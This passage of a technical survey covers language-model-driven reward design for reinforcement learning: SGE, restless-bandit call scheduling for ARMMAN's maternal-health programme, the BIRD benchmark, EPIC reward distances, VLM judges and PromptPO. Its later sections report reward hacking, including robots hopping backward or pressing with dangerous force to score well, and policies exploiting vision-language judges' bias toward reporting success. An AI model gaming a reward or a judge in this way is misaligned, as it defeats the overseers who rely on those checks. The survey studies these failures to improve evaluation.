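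Suppose, for example, that ordinary attempts at a task succeed once in 1,000. A group of 16 attempts then has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If the model instead picks evenly among 20 strategies, one of which works half the time while the others never work, each attempt has a 2.5% chance of succeeding, and the group has a 33% chance of containing a success the agent can learn from.

Szot and colleagues tested SGE on four kinds of task with small models of three to eight billion parameters. These are the success rates on tasks that the agents had not seen in training, averaged over three training runs:

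| | Before training | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult coding problems | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone apps | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household tasks in a simulator | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Tasks using software tools | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The phone test has only 30 tasks, so SGE's gain there is four or five tasks. But SGE led in all four settings, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

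In coding, the untrained model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts each, and more attempts would hardly have raised this. The best rival method reached a success rate of 64% after training. The model trained with SGE reached 73% with a single attempt per problem, so it must have learned to solve some problems that the original model practically never could.

The methods compared with SGE also wrote a strategy before each action, because Szot and colleagues found that this prompt helped every method a little. The large gains therefore came from making the strategies different from one another and from learning from the failed ones. Removing either the separate randomness or the reflection lowered performance, and failed strategies were more useful for reflection than successful ones. SGE barely helped a model with only 600 million parameters, and success stayed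 close to zero, because a model has to know some different approaches before a method can draw them out.

SGE samples many strategies in parallel and tries them all without weighing them first, then uses the rewards to tell which ones worked. Training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of strategy that have worked, so its probabilities roughly reflect which strategies are feasible given what is on the screen. They can't reflect much about value, because every success earns a reward of 1 and every failure earns 0. A strategy's expected value is therefore its probability of success, and the model never has to choose between, for example, a likely reward of 10 and an unlikely reward of 30.

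## Public health calls: choosing among rewards when goals conflict

Most of the tasks so far have goals that nobody would dispute, such as lifting a cube or opening a drawer. A health programme that can telephone only a few of the people it serves must decide whom to call first, and reasonable people disagree about that. Researchers have also used language models to write rewards for this problem, and some of their systems predict how each reward would affect each group before choosing one.

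ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, runs the programme in these studies. It sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 22% of the women drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a woman back. But the programme has about 200,000 women on its lists at any one time and only enough staff for about 1,000 live calls a week, according to *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025).

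### The restless bandit

The standard model of this problem is the restless multi-armed bandit. A one-armed bandit is a slot machine, and a multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with a player who can't play them all. Ordinarily a machine changes only when someone plays it, but in the restless version it changes even when no one does.

Here each woman is an "arm" with two states. She counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. One set of probabilities governs her next state if she gets a call, and another governs it if she doesn't. The planner earns 1 per week for every engaged woman and has to respect a budget:

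$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \le K$$

*N* is the number of women, *a*ᵢ is 1 if woman *i* gets a call this week and 0 otherwise, and *K* is the number of calls the staff can make.

Finding the best schedule for everyone at once is impractical, so planners usually rank the women by a score called the Whittle index. A woman's index is the smallest extra reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good. The planner then calls the *K* women with the highest indices.

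The reward affects which women get calls. In a simplified example where a woman's engagement next week depends only on whether she gets a call, her index is the discount factor (0.9 here) times the reward for her engagement times the amount by which a call raises her probability of engaging.

| | Older woman | Younger woman |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of engagement without a call | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Chance of engagement with a call | 0.40 | 0.60 |
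| Index if both earn a reward of 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Index if the older woman earns 2 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

When the planner can make only one call, it phones the younger woman under the first reward and the older woman under the second. Switching from the first reward to the second lowers the expected number of engaged women from 0.8 to 0.7.

Unlike most methods in the previous sections, this one has a long record in the field. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, calls chosen by the bandit reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with no live calls, while calling women in rotation reduced it by 5%. A later study also asked women about their health. Women the system had chosen for calls scored 0.31 on whether they were still taking calcium pills, compared with 0.24 for similar women who weren't called. The difference for iron pills was smaller and could easily be due to chance. ARMMAN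 put the system, called SAHELI, into regular use in April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers. Its reward is always 1 for each engaged woman, whoever she is.

### From a stated priority to a reward

Priorities change, for instance when a programme moves into a new region. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, let an official state a priority in a sentence and had the language model Gemini Pro write the reward. Their system, DLM, works in a loop:

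1. The official writes a request, such as "slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution".
2. The model reads the request and a list of features, such as age band, income bracket and who owns the phone. It writes candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of features.
3. The system trains a calling policy on each candidate in simulation and reports each group's share of all the engaged weeks.
4. The model picks the candidate whose shares best fit the request, and this candidate goes into the next prompt.

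In one search for the request about older women, the model chose a candidate reward function that gave the oldest group 32% of the engaged weeks over one that gave it 28%. Eureka makes this choice by benchmark score, but DLM has no such score and relies on the model's interpretation of the simulated outcomes.

Behari and colleagues built the simulation from the records of 7,668 women and drew 48 of them for each test. They wrote 16 requests and, for each, a reward that they considered correct and hid from the model. DLM had two rounds, with two candidate rewards in each. Scores were scaled so that 0 means calling women at random and 1 means using a policy trained on the hidden reward. ARMMAN's fixed reward averaged 0.57, DLM's first attempt 0.85 and its revised reward 0.92. (The main text gives 0.87 and 0.93 for DLM, but the scores for the 16 requests average to the lower figures.) Revision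 clearly helped on eight requests and lowered the score on four.

The hidden rewards are a questionable standard. Most requests asked the system to focus "slightly" on some group, but the hidden rewards gave 2.1 for an engaged woman in that group and 0.1 for any other, a ratio of 21 to 1. One of DLM's rewards for the oldest group gave 1.2 and 1 instead, which fits the wording better.

A high score also doesn't show that the model understood the request. For the vaguest request, the model had to infer which women might have technical trouble reaching a phone. The hidden reward favoured women whose phone belongs to a husband or another relative. On average, only 6% of the features in DLM's revised rewards were the intended ones, yet the policies scored 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may have found other features that correlate with the intended ones.

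### Can the loop find the right weights?

Behari and colleagues also argue theoretically that a language model can find good weights. They assume that the correct reward depends on only a few features and that the model already knows which ones. The model can then try weights from a grid, such as 0.1, 1 and 10, raising one weight at a time for as long as the simulated outcome improves. The number of trials is proportional to the number of features times the number of grid points. They prove that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can carry out this search.

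The proof assumes monotonicity, meaning that the outcome never gets worse if no weight moves further from its correct value. This fails in simple cases because only the ratio between the weights affects who gets called. Suppose the correct weights are 1 for group A and 2 for group B. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 produce the same calls, so their outcome is as good as possible. Weights of 1 and 0.3 are closer to the correct values for both groups, but they favour A over B, whereas the correct weights favour B.

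Even when the assumption holds, the proof shows only that some transformer could run the search, not that Gemini does. DLM tried only four rewards per request in the experiments, which is too few for a search of this kind. The evidence for DLM therefore comes from its test scores.

### Two goals and three rewards

When a request is to favour both low-income women and older women, the two groups compete for the same calls. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found that DLM handled such requests unpredictably. It sometimes picked a reward that strongly favoured one group, and sometimes a dominated reward, meaning that another candidate was better for one group and at least as good for the other.

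The system picks the final reward by a rule that the user has chosen, instead of leaving the choice to the language model. It first generates 20 candidate rewards with DLM's evolutionary search, then scores each candidate separately on each part of the request. To score "favour low-income women", it has the language model write a reward for that part alone, simulates the calls that the candidate would lead to, and measures how much they raise this single-goal reward compared with ARMMAN's usual policy. Depending on the user's rule, it then selects the candidate whose scores have the highest sum (utilitarian), product (Nash) or minimum (egalitarian).

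Here is an invented case with three candidates:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.90 | 0.20 | **1.10** | 0.180 | 0.20 |
| Candidate B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | **0.275** | **0.50** |
| Candidate C | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.225 | 0.30 |

None of the three is dominated. A has the highest sum, doing a lot for the first goal and little for the second. B has the highest product and the highest minimum.

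A user who prefers B can't get it here by keeping the sum and giving the second goal more weight. Once the second goal counts about 9% more than the first, the choice changes directly from A to C. The rules therefore reflect different ideas of fairness, and adjusting the weights can't always turn one rule into another.

Simulated scores contain errors, and *Balancing Act* bounds how much they can worsen the choice of reward. If every estimated score is between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen reward is at least α² times as good as the best one under the user's rule. With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%.

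The bound requires positive scores, but a candidate that harms a group gets a negative one. With negative scores, the product rule can also pick a harmful reward. A reward that worsens results on both goals by 30% has a product of 0.09, which is higher than the 0.06 of a reward that improves them by 20% and 30%. The system would have to shift all the scores above zero before applying the rule.

### Simulated scores against the model's choice

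The main test simulated 2,100 women, 210 calls a week and 12 weeks. Verma and colleagues combined 12 two-part requests with 15 versions of the population. The figures below are changes in the engagement of the two favoured groups, relative to ARMMAN's usual reward:

| How the system chose | Sum of the two changes | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model picks (DLM) | 6.2% | −5.3% |
| Simulated scores, highest sum | 21.5% | 2.2% |
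| Simulated scores, highest product | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Simulated scores, highest minimum | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Model's ratings, highest sum | 8.7% | −6.5% |
| Model's ratings, highest product | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| Model's ratings, highest minimum | 8.2% | −1.6% |

In the last three rows, the language model rated each candidate from 1 to 5 on each goal, and the rule combined the ratings. Two of these versions did little better than DLM, and the third did worse. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring by simulation, and a formal rule adds little when the scores are poor.

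Oddly, the rule that maximizes the minimum didn't produce a higher minimum than the rule that maximizes the sum. One reason may be that "low income" has no exact meaning. The final measure counted only the lowest income bracket, while the scores came from rewards in which the model had set its own cutoff. When the researchers counted the two most extreme groups for each feature, the minimum rule did better, at 0.3% against −1.2% for the sum rule.

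Across the three most extreme groups, even the sum rule's combined change was −3.4%, so its gains for the very poorest or very oldest women came partly at the expense of women almost as poor or as old. An official who asks to prioritize "low income" women may not want that tradeoff.

The size of all these effects is also uncertain because the researchers artificially generated the benefit each group gets from a live call. ARMMAN's data contain too few live calls to estimate that benefit reliably.

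The same approach can limit side effects. Favouring low-income women tends to take calls away from better-educated women, even if the user didn't mention education. The user can add a goal of not shifting engagement between education levels, and the system then scores each candidate reward on how much it does so. Over one-part and two-part requests, such extra goals cut the average unintended shift from 0.32 to 0.10 without reducing the benefit to the favoured groups. Adding the same goals to DLM's prompt cut the shift only from 0.30 to 0.28 and eliminated the benefit.

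### Later systems

DLM replaces the programme's reward with a new one, which can greatly reduce total engagement. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) keeps the original reward and has the language model write a small bonus to add to it. After each simulation, the model receives the changes in total engagement and in the favoured group's share of the calls, then revises the bonus. In one run, a bonus of 0.02 for calling older women and a penalty of 0.01 for calling younger ones raised the older women's share from 47.6% to 53.3%, while total engagement fell by 0.7%.

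Xiong and Tambe prove that the process converges to a result that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other. But they assume that the model's written feedback points in roughly the right direction on average, which is the most important thing to know about the feedback.

In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid repeated simulation. They trained a small open model on another language model's judgements of 9,500 comparisons between rewards, giving less weight to uncertain judgements. The trained model writes a reward in one step, and a charity can use it without sending data to a commercial provider. Policies based on its rewards scored up to 5,905 when measured by human-written rewards, compared with 6,073 for DLM.

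Managers can steer the calls without a language model. In *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024), a manager comments on how many calls each group has received, and the system learns new rewards from these comments.

Nor does a language model have to write a reward at all. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, worked with the country's Ministry of Health on which rural health posts to upgrade. Their language model reads expert advice and proposes how many upgrades each district should get, and a conventional algorithm picks the sites. The plan is certain to reach at least this fraction of the best possible population coverage:

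$$1 - e^{-\alpha\beta}$$

Here α is the share of sites for which the algorithm can override the model, and β sets how readily it does so. With both at 1, the guarantee is 63%. But the tests of written feedback used α = 0, where the guarantee is zero. The advice in those tests also came from a language model rather than Ethiopian experts.

All these tests used simulated outcomes, so SAHELI's field results support the restless bandit with its fixed reward but don't test rewards written by a language model. *Decisions and Deployment* mentions steering by language model only as a direction for further research.

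### Priorities as alternatives

The system in *Balancing Act* has several parts of a planner. It lists alternatives, estimates what each would achieve for each goal, and chooses by an explicit rule, so a change in the estimates can change the choice. The estimates serve the same purpose as a strategy's expected value, but with a separate figure for each goal. Comparing alternatives this way is practical because simulating a calling policy takes little computing time. Generating 360 candidates took about three hours on an ordinary computer, most of it spent waiting for the language model. Feasibility is hardly a concern, since every candidate stays within the 210 calls a week and no robot has to learn a difficult movement.

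The alternatives, however, are priorities for allocating calls. One candidate gives more weight to income and another to age, and the same ranking method then picks which women to call that week. The ranking looks ahead by counting the later weeks of engagement that a call may bring, but it scores each woman separately.

One strategy might be to phone every woman once in her first month, before most dropouts happen, and save the remaining calls for those who lapse later. Another might be to concentrate on one district until engaged mothers there start to encourage their neighbours. DLM's rewards can't express either plan, because they depend only on a woman's current engagement and her recorded features. The selection rules would work just as well on simulated results for whole plans, but someone would first have to write the plans and model how neighbours influence one another.

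## What a matched comparison of the methods found

Most comparisons so far come from the teams that built the winning systems. Each team chose its own tasks, learning algorithm and language model, so a lead over Eureka in one paper is hard to compare with a lead in another. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark meant to fix this by running many methods through the same program on the same tasks.

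### Fourteen methods in one program

BIRD divides reward design into four stages: generating rewards, training policies, evaluating them, and selecting what to carry forward. In BIRD, a method is a file of settings for these stages. One setting determines whether each policy starts training from scratch or from the best policy so far.

The researchers wrote 14 published methods in this form. Ten appeared above, including Eureka, RDA and the Gran Turismo system. The other four are R\*, ROSKA, LaRes and LIMEN. R\* copies terms from one reward into another without calling a language model and refits their constants. ROSKA starts each policy from a blend of the previous best policy and a random one. LaRes trains a population of agents that share their experience. LIMEN searches over what the agent observes as well as its reward.

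They then compared six of the 14 (Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\*, CARD and RDA) on 21 simulated tasks. Ten are Meta-World tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. Five are classic control tasks from Gym MuJoCo, such as making a one-legged robot hop. Four are Assistax tasks in which an arm helps a person, for instance by feeding them or scratching an itch. The last two, walking and crawling, come from HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search produced eight rewards in each of five rounds and trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

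Matching the methods required changing them. Eureka got half its usual number of candidates per round, RF-Agent got five rounds instead of 11, and REvolve used automatic scores instead of human votes. A method that did badly in this comparison might do better in its original form.

The researchers also deliberately chose a fairly weak learning algorithm, PPO with default settings, for the Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks. A stronger algorithm solves several of the Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would have hidden the differences between methods. The choice of method may therefore matter very little for a practitioner with a good learning algorithm and an easy task.

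### The ranking

Two new recipes from the BIRD researchers, ERA-S and ERA-U, ranked first and second. ERA-S chooses the best candidate of each round using the task's success signal or the return under the reference reward. ERA-U has access to neither and uses a VLM's ratings of the rollouts instead, as RDA does.

No method won everywhere. Leaving out one balancing task on which every method reached the maximum, these are the numbers of tasks on which each had the highest average score:

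| Method | Tasks led |
|---|---|
| ERA-S | 9 |
| ERA-U | 3 |
| ERA-S and ERA-U tied | 1 |
| RDA | 2 |
| REvolve | 2 |
| RF-Agent | 2 |
| Eureka | 1 |
| R\* | 0 |
| CARD | 0 |

The count is crude because it gives a tiny lead the same weight as a large one. Still, REvolve and RF-Agent, which use elaborate searches, led no more often than RDA, which carries forward one winner per round and is not given the score. CARD performed worse than the others, but the gap was smaller than the researchers expected, given that CARD used about a tenth of the training steps.

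The researchers had used seven of the 21 tasks while developing their methods, four of them to build ERA-U. This could have favoured the new recipes, but excluding those tasks did not change either one's rank.

### Thirty design choices, one at a time

The researchers also tested 30 design choices separately. Fifteen concern what goes into the prompt and how the model writes the reward, two concern training, nine concern evaluation and feedback, and four concern selection. They switched each choice on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, and ran five searches per combination on nine tasks. The effect size is a standardized difference called Glass's Δ:

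$$\Delta = \frac{\text{score with the choice} - \text{score without it}}{\text{standard deviation without it}}$$

If a choice raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.60 on a task where the baseline methods' scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, Δ is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to average results measured in different units, such as success rate and distance travelled.

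Only four of the 30 choices clearly helped. Many others, including several of the researchers' own ideas, didn't help consistently across tasks and methods. Even some of the four may be false positives, because in 30 tests one or two 95% confidence intervals should exclude zero by chance. The evidence is probably stronger for the broader result that a feature that improved one system in its inventors' tests often does nothing elsewhere.

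### How the researchers built ERA

ERA-U is the product of a small search over methods. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations in four waves, usually changing one thing at a time, and measured success on four of the harder Meta-World tasks. These are some of the results, as differences from RDA's success rate:

| Configuration | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Check rewards against expert rollouts; stop weak training runs early | +0.13 | +0.02 to +0.23 |
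| Give each sample a different persona | −0.17 | −0.31 to −0.01 |
| Borrow terms from the best earlier rewards | +0.15 | 0.00 to +0.28 |
| State a design thought before the code | +0.13 | −0.01 to +0.25 |
| The same, without the expert rollouts | +0.01 | −0.11 to +0.12 |
| ERA-U | +0.21 | +0.11 to +0.32 |

The check in the first row resembles CARD's. It accepts a reward function only if it scores an expert higher than a policy that acts at random. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, so a current model apparently almost never makes such a basic mistake on these tasks. Yet the advantage over RDA nearly vanished when the researchers removed the check. The model and the judge had also seen the expert's score under each reward function, which may have helped them, but the intervals overlap so much that the drop could be due to chance.

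In the last step, the researchers turned off early stopping, raised the number of trained policies to 40, and kept the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training instead of the final version. (Policies sometimes get worse late in training.) Because they made all three changes at once, the result doesn't show which one produced the gain.

ERA-S ranks candidates by a different signal, and the researchers didn't run a separate search for it. Both recipes also start each policy from the best one so far, as RDA does, and show the model the last four turns of the search. Most of these components are simple, and none is a new search method.

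### One plan in the prompt

Two of the 30 design choices come close to planning. One adds a list of subtasks to the prompt. The other is RF-Agent's design thought, a sentence that states the idea behind a reward. Either could help by making the model settle on a course of behaviour before it writes code. But none of the 30 has the model write two courses of behaviour and choose between them, so even a large effect would suggest only that having a plan helps, not that comparing plans does.

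The search gives little reason to credit ERA's success to these two choices, although design thought is part of the recipe and ERA-U grew out of RDA, which divides every task into subtasks. None of the recorded changes removes the subtask list, so the researchers never measured how ERA-U performs without it. In RDA's own tests, the list added little to alignment. The configuration with design thought but without expert rollouts performed about as well as RDA. The large gain came with the three later changes, which have nothing to do with planning.

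The persona experiment is also relevant to planning. Giving the model a different persona for each sample is an easy way to get more varied reward functions, but it lowered the success rate. This suggests that variety alone doesn't help much if nothing selects the promising variants before training. The evidence is limited because the experiment ran only three searches per task, and fewer on some, and it varied personas rather than strategies.

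### Many candidates or many rounds

A search with a fixed budget can try many rewards at once, or try a few at a time and revise them over several rounds. With 16 candidates per search, Eureka benefited from several rounds on only three of the ten Meta-World tasks. With 80 candidates, that benefit nearly disappeared. One round of 80, in which the model never sees a result, had about the same success rate as ten rounds of eight. Making the rounds smaller or larger as the search went on also made little difference.

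To see how this can happen, suppose that each reward has a 3% chance of solving the task, and that feedback raises the chance to 10% for the second half of the search.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one success, no feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39% | 66% |
| 80 | 91% | 99.6% |

Feedback often decides whether the search succeeds when the budget is small, but with a large budget success depends mostly on luck. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, likewise found that the average candidate fails and that good reward functions come from running the search several times.

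In a matched comparison, much of Eureka's success on tasks like these may come from sampling many reward functions and keeping the best, and less from the model's reasoning about what went wrong. The measure slightly favours this interpretation because it counts only the best policy found.

### Do the rewards approach the human one?

Revision might work by gradually rediscovering the reward that the benchmark's designers wrote. To test this, the BIRD researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from that reference reward, using a distance called EPIC. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC to compare rewards without training a policy. A trained policy can behave well even when its reward is wrong. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward prefers A to C and C to B, the agent still goes to A. The mistake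 shows only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C instead of B.

EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping, which changes the numbers in a reward but not the best policy. It replaces each reward *R* with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Capital letters inside the brackets are states and actions drawn at random. Suppose someone has added the shaping term γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward. The average reward from *s*′ then contains −Φ(*s*′), which is multiplied by γ and cancels γΦ(*s*′). The average reward from *s* contains −Φ(*s*), and subtracting it cancels the −Φ(*s*) in the shaping term. The last term in the brackets removes the constants that remain.

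EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the units of the two rewards don't matter. Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

On the Meta-World tasks, rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were at an average distance of about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. The distance was about 0.3 for the Gran Turismo method and 0.65 for random rewards. The model's rewards resembled the human ones from the start, but revision didn't bring them closer. Over five rounds, the average distance rose slightly for every method. Among 40 combinations of method and task, it fell significantly in one and rose significantly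 in ten. On four MuJoCo tasks, only CARD's rewards moved closer to the reference. Closeness to the reference didn't predict a better benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo.

Part of the explanation may be that EPIC compares which behavior two rewards encourage, but not how easily an agent can learn from them. A sparse reward and the same reward with potential-based shaping have an EPIC distance of 0, yet an agent may learn quickly from one and never from the other.

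A small distance is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by learning from the wrong reward, but only if the sample covers the transitions that the best policies make. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is sound, so a small value alone isn't a guarantee. The BIRD researchers took their transitions from competent policies, so two reward functions could give the same values on all of those transitions and still give different values to a robot that has found a way to cheat.

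### High scores for strange behaviour

The benchmark score may not measure what people want. Two of the BIRD researchers therefore rated 257 video clips from 22 tasks without knowing which method had produced them. They rated completion, meaning how fully the behaviour achieved the task, and, on most clips, naturalness, meaning how closely it matched their idea of how the task should be done. The table gives both measures of success on a scale from 0 to 1:

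| | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The raters' overall average is almost equal to the average score, but only because differences in opposite directions cancel out. On Assistax, the ratings were higher than the scores because the arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, and the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, the ratings were much lower than the scores because the raters saw little they would call walking or crawling.

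Nine of the 67 humanoid policies reached more than 75% on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The learning algorithm might have caused this, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backward and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. The reward for walking combines an upright posture, forward speed and low effort, none of which requires the robot to take steps.

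In a more worrying example, an assistive robot pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Viewers could not tell from a video how hard it was pressing.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward function is flawed, and the fix is to change what it rewards. In the second, the environment is too loosely constrained, and the fix is to correct the simulator or add a rule. Backward hopping is of the first kind. The pressing robot could be either, since a designer could penalize the force or end the episode as soon as the force becomes dangerous.

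Across all tasks, 75 clips had high completion ratings, and 11 of those looked very unnatural. Completion and naturalness were otherwise closely correlated (0.83). The sample is small, and both raters knew the tasks well. On the 24 clips that both rated for completion, they gave the same rating 42% of the time and typically differed by about half a point on a five-point scale.

### Can a model do the judging?

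ERA-U came second with a VLM as its only judge, so a model's ratings can guide a search. But the judge was weakest on good policies. The raters' completion scores differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, for both poor and good policies. Claude Opus 5's scores were about as close to the benchmark on poor and middling policies, but on the best ones the average difference rose to about 0.42. Not every difference is an error, because the humanoid benchmark score is misleading. Still, if the judge can't tell good policies from very good ones, the search will probably stop improving early.

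The judge also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed this when they inspected the clips, and the researchers rendered them again from better angles. They also found some inaccurate task descriptions. In an automatic loop, such errors would have affected every later round.

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested visual judges more broadly in *FailBench*. They had 13 models decide whether each of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The models did well when an object's visible movement showed whether the attempt had succeeded, and badly when success depended on contact. None scored above 0.60 on precise assembly tasks.

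Training a model specifically to judge robots didn't help. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, below general models such as GPT-4o (0.69), although it had beaten much larger models on its own benchmark. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialized models with their original versions, and all five had become worse. A judge can therefore do well on data like its training set but poorly on another laboratory's robot.

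When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to classify the outcome as a success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the part that determined the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 percentage points.

Robots can learn to exploit the bias toward success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot that had to assemble a nut collected more and more reward from a VLM without ever completing the task. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with a model's estimates of progress as the only reward. With GPT-5 as the judge, robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks. Most of the failures were reward hacking, with high estimated progress and little real success.

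The paper's own model, SOLE-R1, got robots to that level on 24 tasks. The researchers trained it partly on videos of imperfect attempts, including some made by reversing sections of successful ones so that the robot appeared to undo its work. Its failures more often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from. Such failures are safer because a robot that learns nothing is easy to notice. When the researchers trained the model only on expert videos, reward hacking rose substantially.

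A model judge can also score a success too low. In the RoboReward paper by Lee and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave only 2 points out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open.

These findings are a reason not to make a model the only overseer of an automatic search. The BIRD researchers recommend systematically checking whether the judge can see the relevant outcome and whether its ratings follow the intended goal. *FailBench* didn't give its judges force readings, so it doesn't show how much those would help. The BIRD researchers also expect the gap between score and naturalness to widen as reward search improves, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it is plausible because a better search would find the robot's backward hopping sooner.

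### What the comparison leaves out

BIRD covers only robotic control, so its ranking may not hold for games, web tasks or public health. It also used the same model to write all the rewards. A weaker model might benefit more from feedback and checks, while a stronger one might make the methods even harder to tell apart. The benchmarks are public, so the model may have seen their reward functions during training.

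None of the 14 methods writes several strategies, estimates how feasible and valuable each is, and trains on the best. BIRD therefore provides no evidence for or against that approach, but the researchers could use it to test the approach by adding a strategy-choosing stage before reward generation and giving the resulting method the same 40 policies as the others.

### Writing the policy instead

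In all the methods that the BIRD researchers compared, a language model writes the reward and a learning algorithm produces the behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, instead had the language model write the policy for a given reward. Their system, PromptPO, gives Gemini 3 Pro the reward function in Python, along with descriptions of what the agent observes and can do. The model writes ten policies as ordinary programs, and the system runs them. The system then puts the best one into the next prompt, with its results and a short written reflection, and never trains a neural network.

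PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement learning algorithm in 15 of 19 environments, and in 11 it needed less than a tenth as much interaction with the environment. Neither approach solved two of the 15. The comparison also favors PromptPO by design, because the learning algorithms start with no knowledge of the tasks, while Gemini was trained on text about many of them. In one case, Gemini reproduced a maze layout from public documentation, so the researchers had to draw a new maze.

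The type of action made a large difference. In four Meta-World tasks, where an action moves the robot's hand a short distance, PromptPO needed far less interaction than reinforcement learning and did better on picking up and placing an object. Its programs were proportional controllers, which move the hand faster the farther it is from its target. In six MuJoCo tasks, where an action sets the torque on each joint, PromptPO did worse than reinforcement learning on four. It is much harder to describe in words which torques keep a hopping robot upright than where a hand should go next.

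Three of those Meta-World tasks (opening a door, opening a drawer, and picking up and placing an object) are also among the ten that BIRD used. For tasks like these, training 40 policies to find a good reward may be a compute-heavy way to get behaviour that a model can write directly.

In some randomly generated grid worlds, the programs themselves planned. Without being told to, the model wrote programs that estimated from experience how often each kind of square let the agent through, then ran a standard algorithm such as value iteration to calculate the expected return from every square. These programs compared moves by their chance of success and their value, though only from one square to the next.

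Two of the grid worlds required something closer to a strategy. The agent had to visit two special squares in the right order before reaching the goal earned a reward, like fetching a key before going to a door. Neither PromptPO nor reinforcement learning found this rule. When the researchers added it to the prompt, PromptPO wrote a program that followed it.

PromptPO can therefore replace a learned policy when a model can reason in words about the observations, the actions and the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill expect it to struggle when the reward is a neural network, such as the VLM rewards for robots that learn from video. It also needs a reward function, so someone still has to write one that doesn't reward hopping backward.
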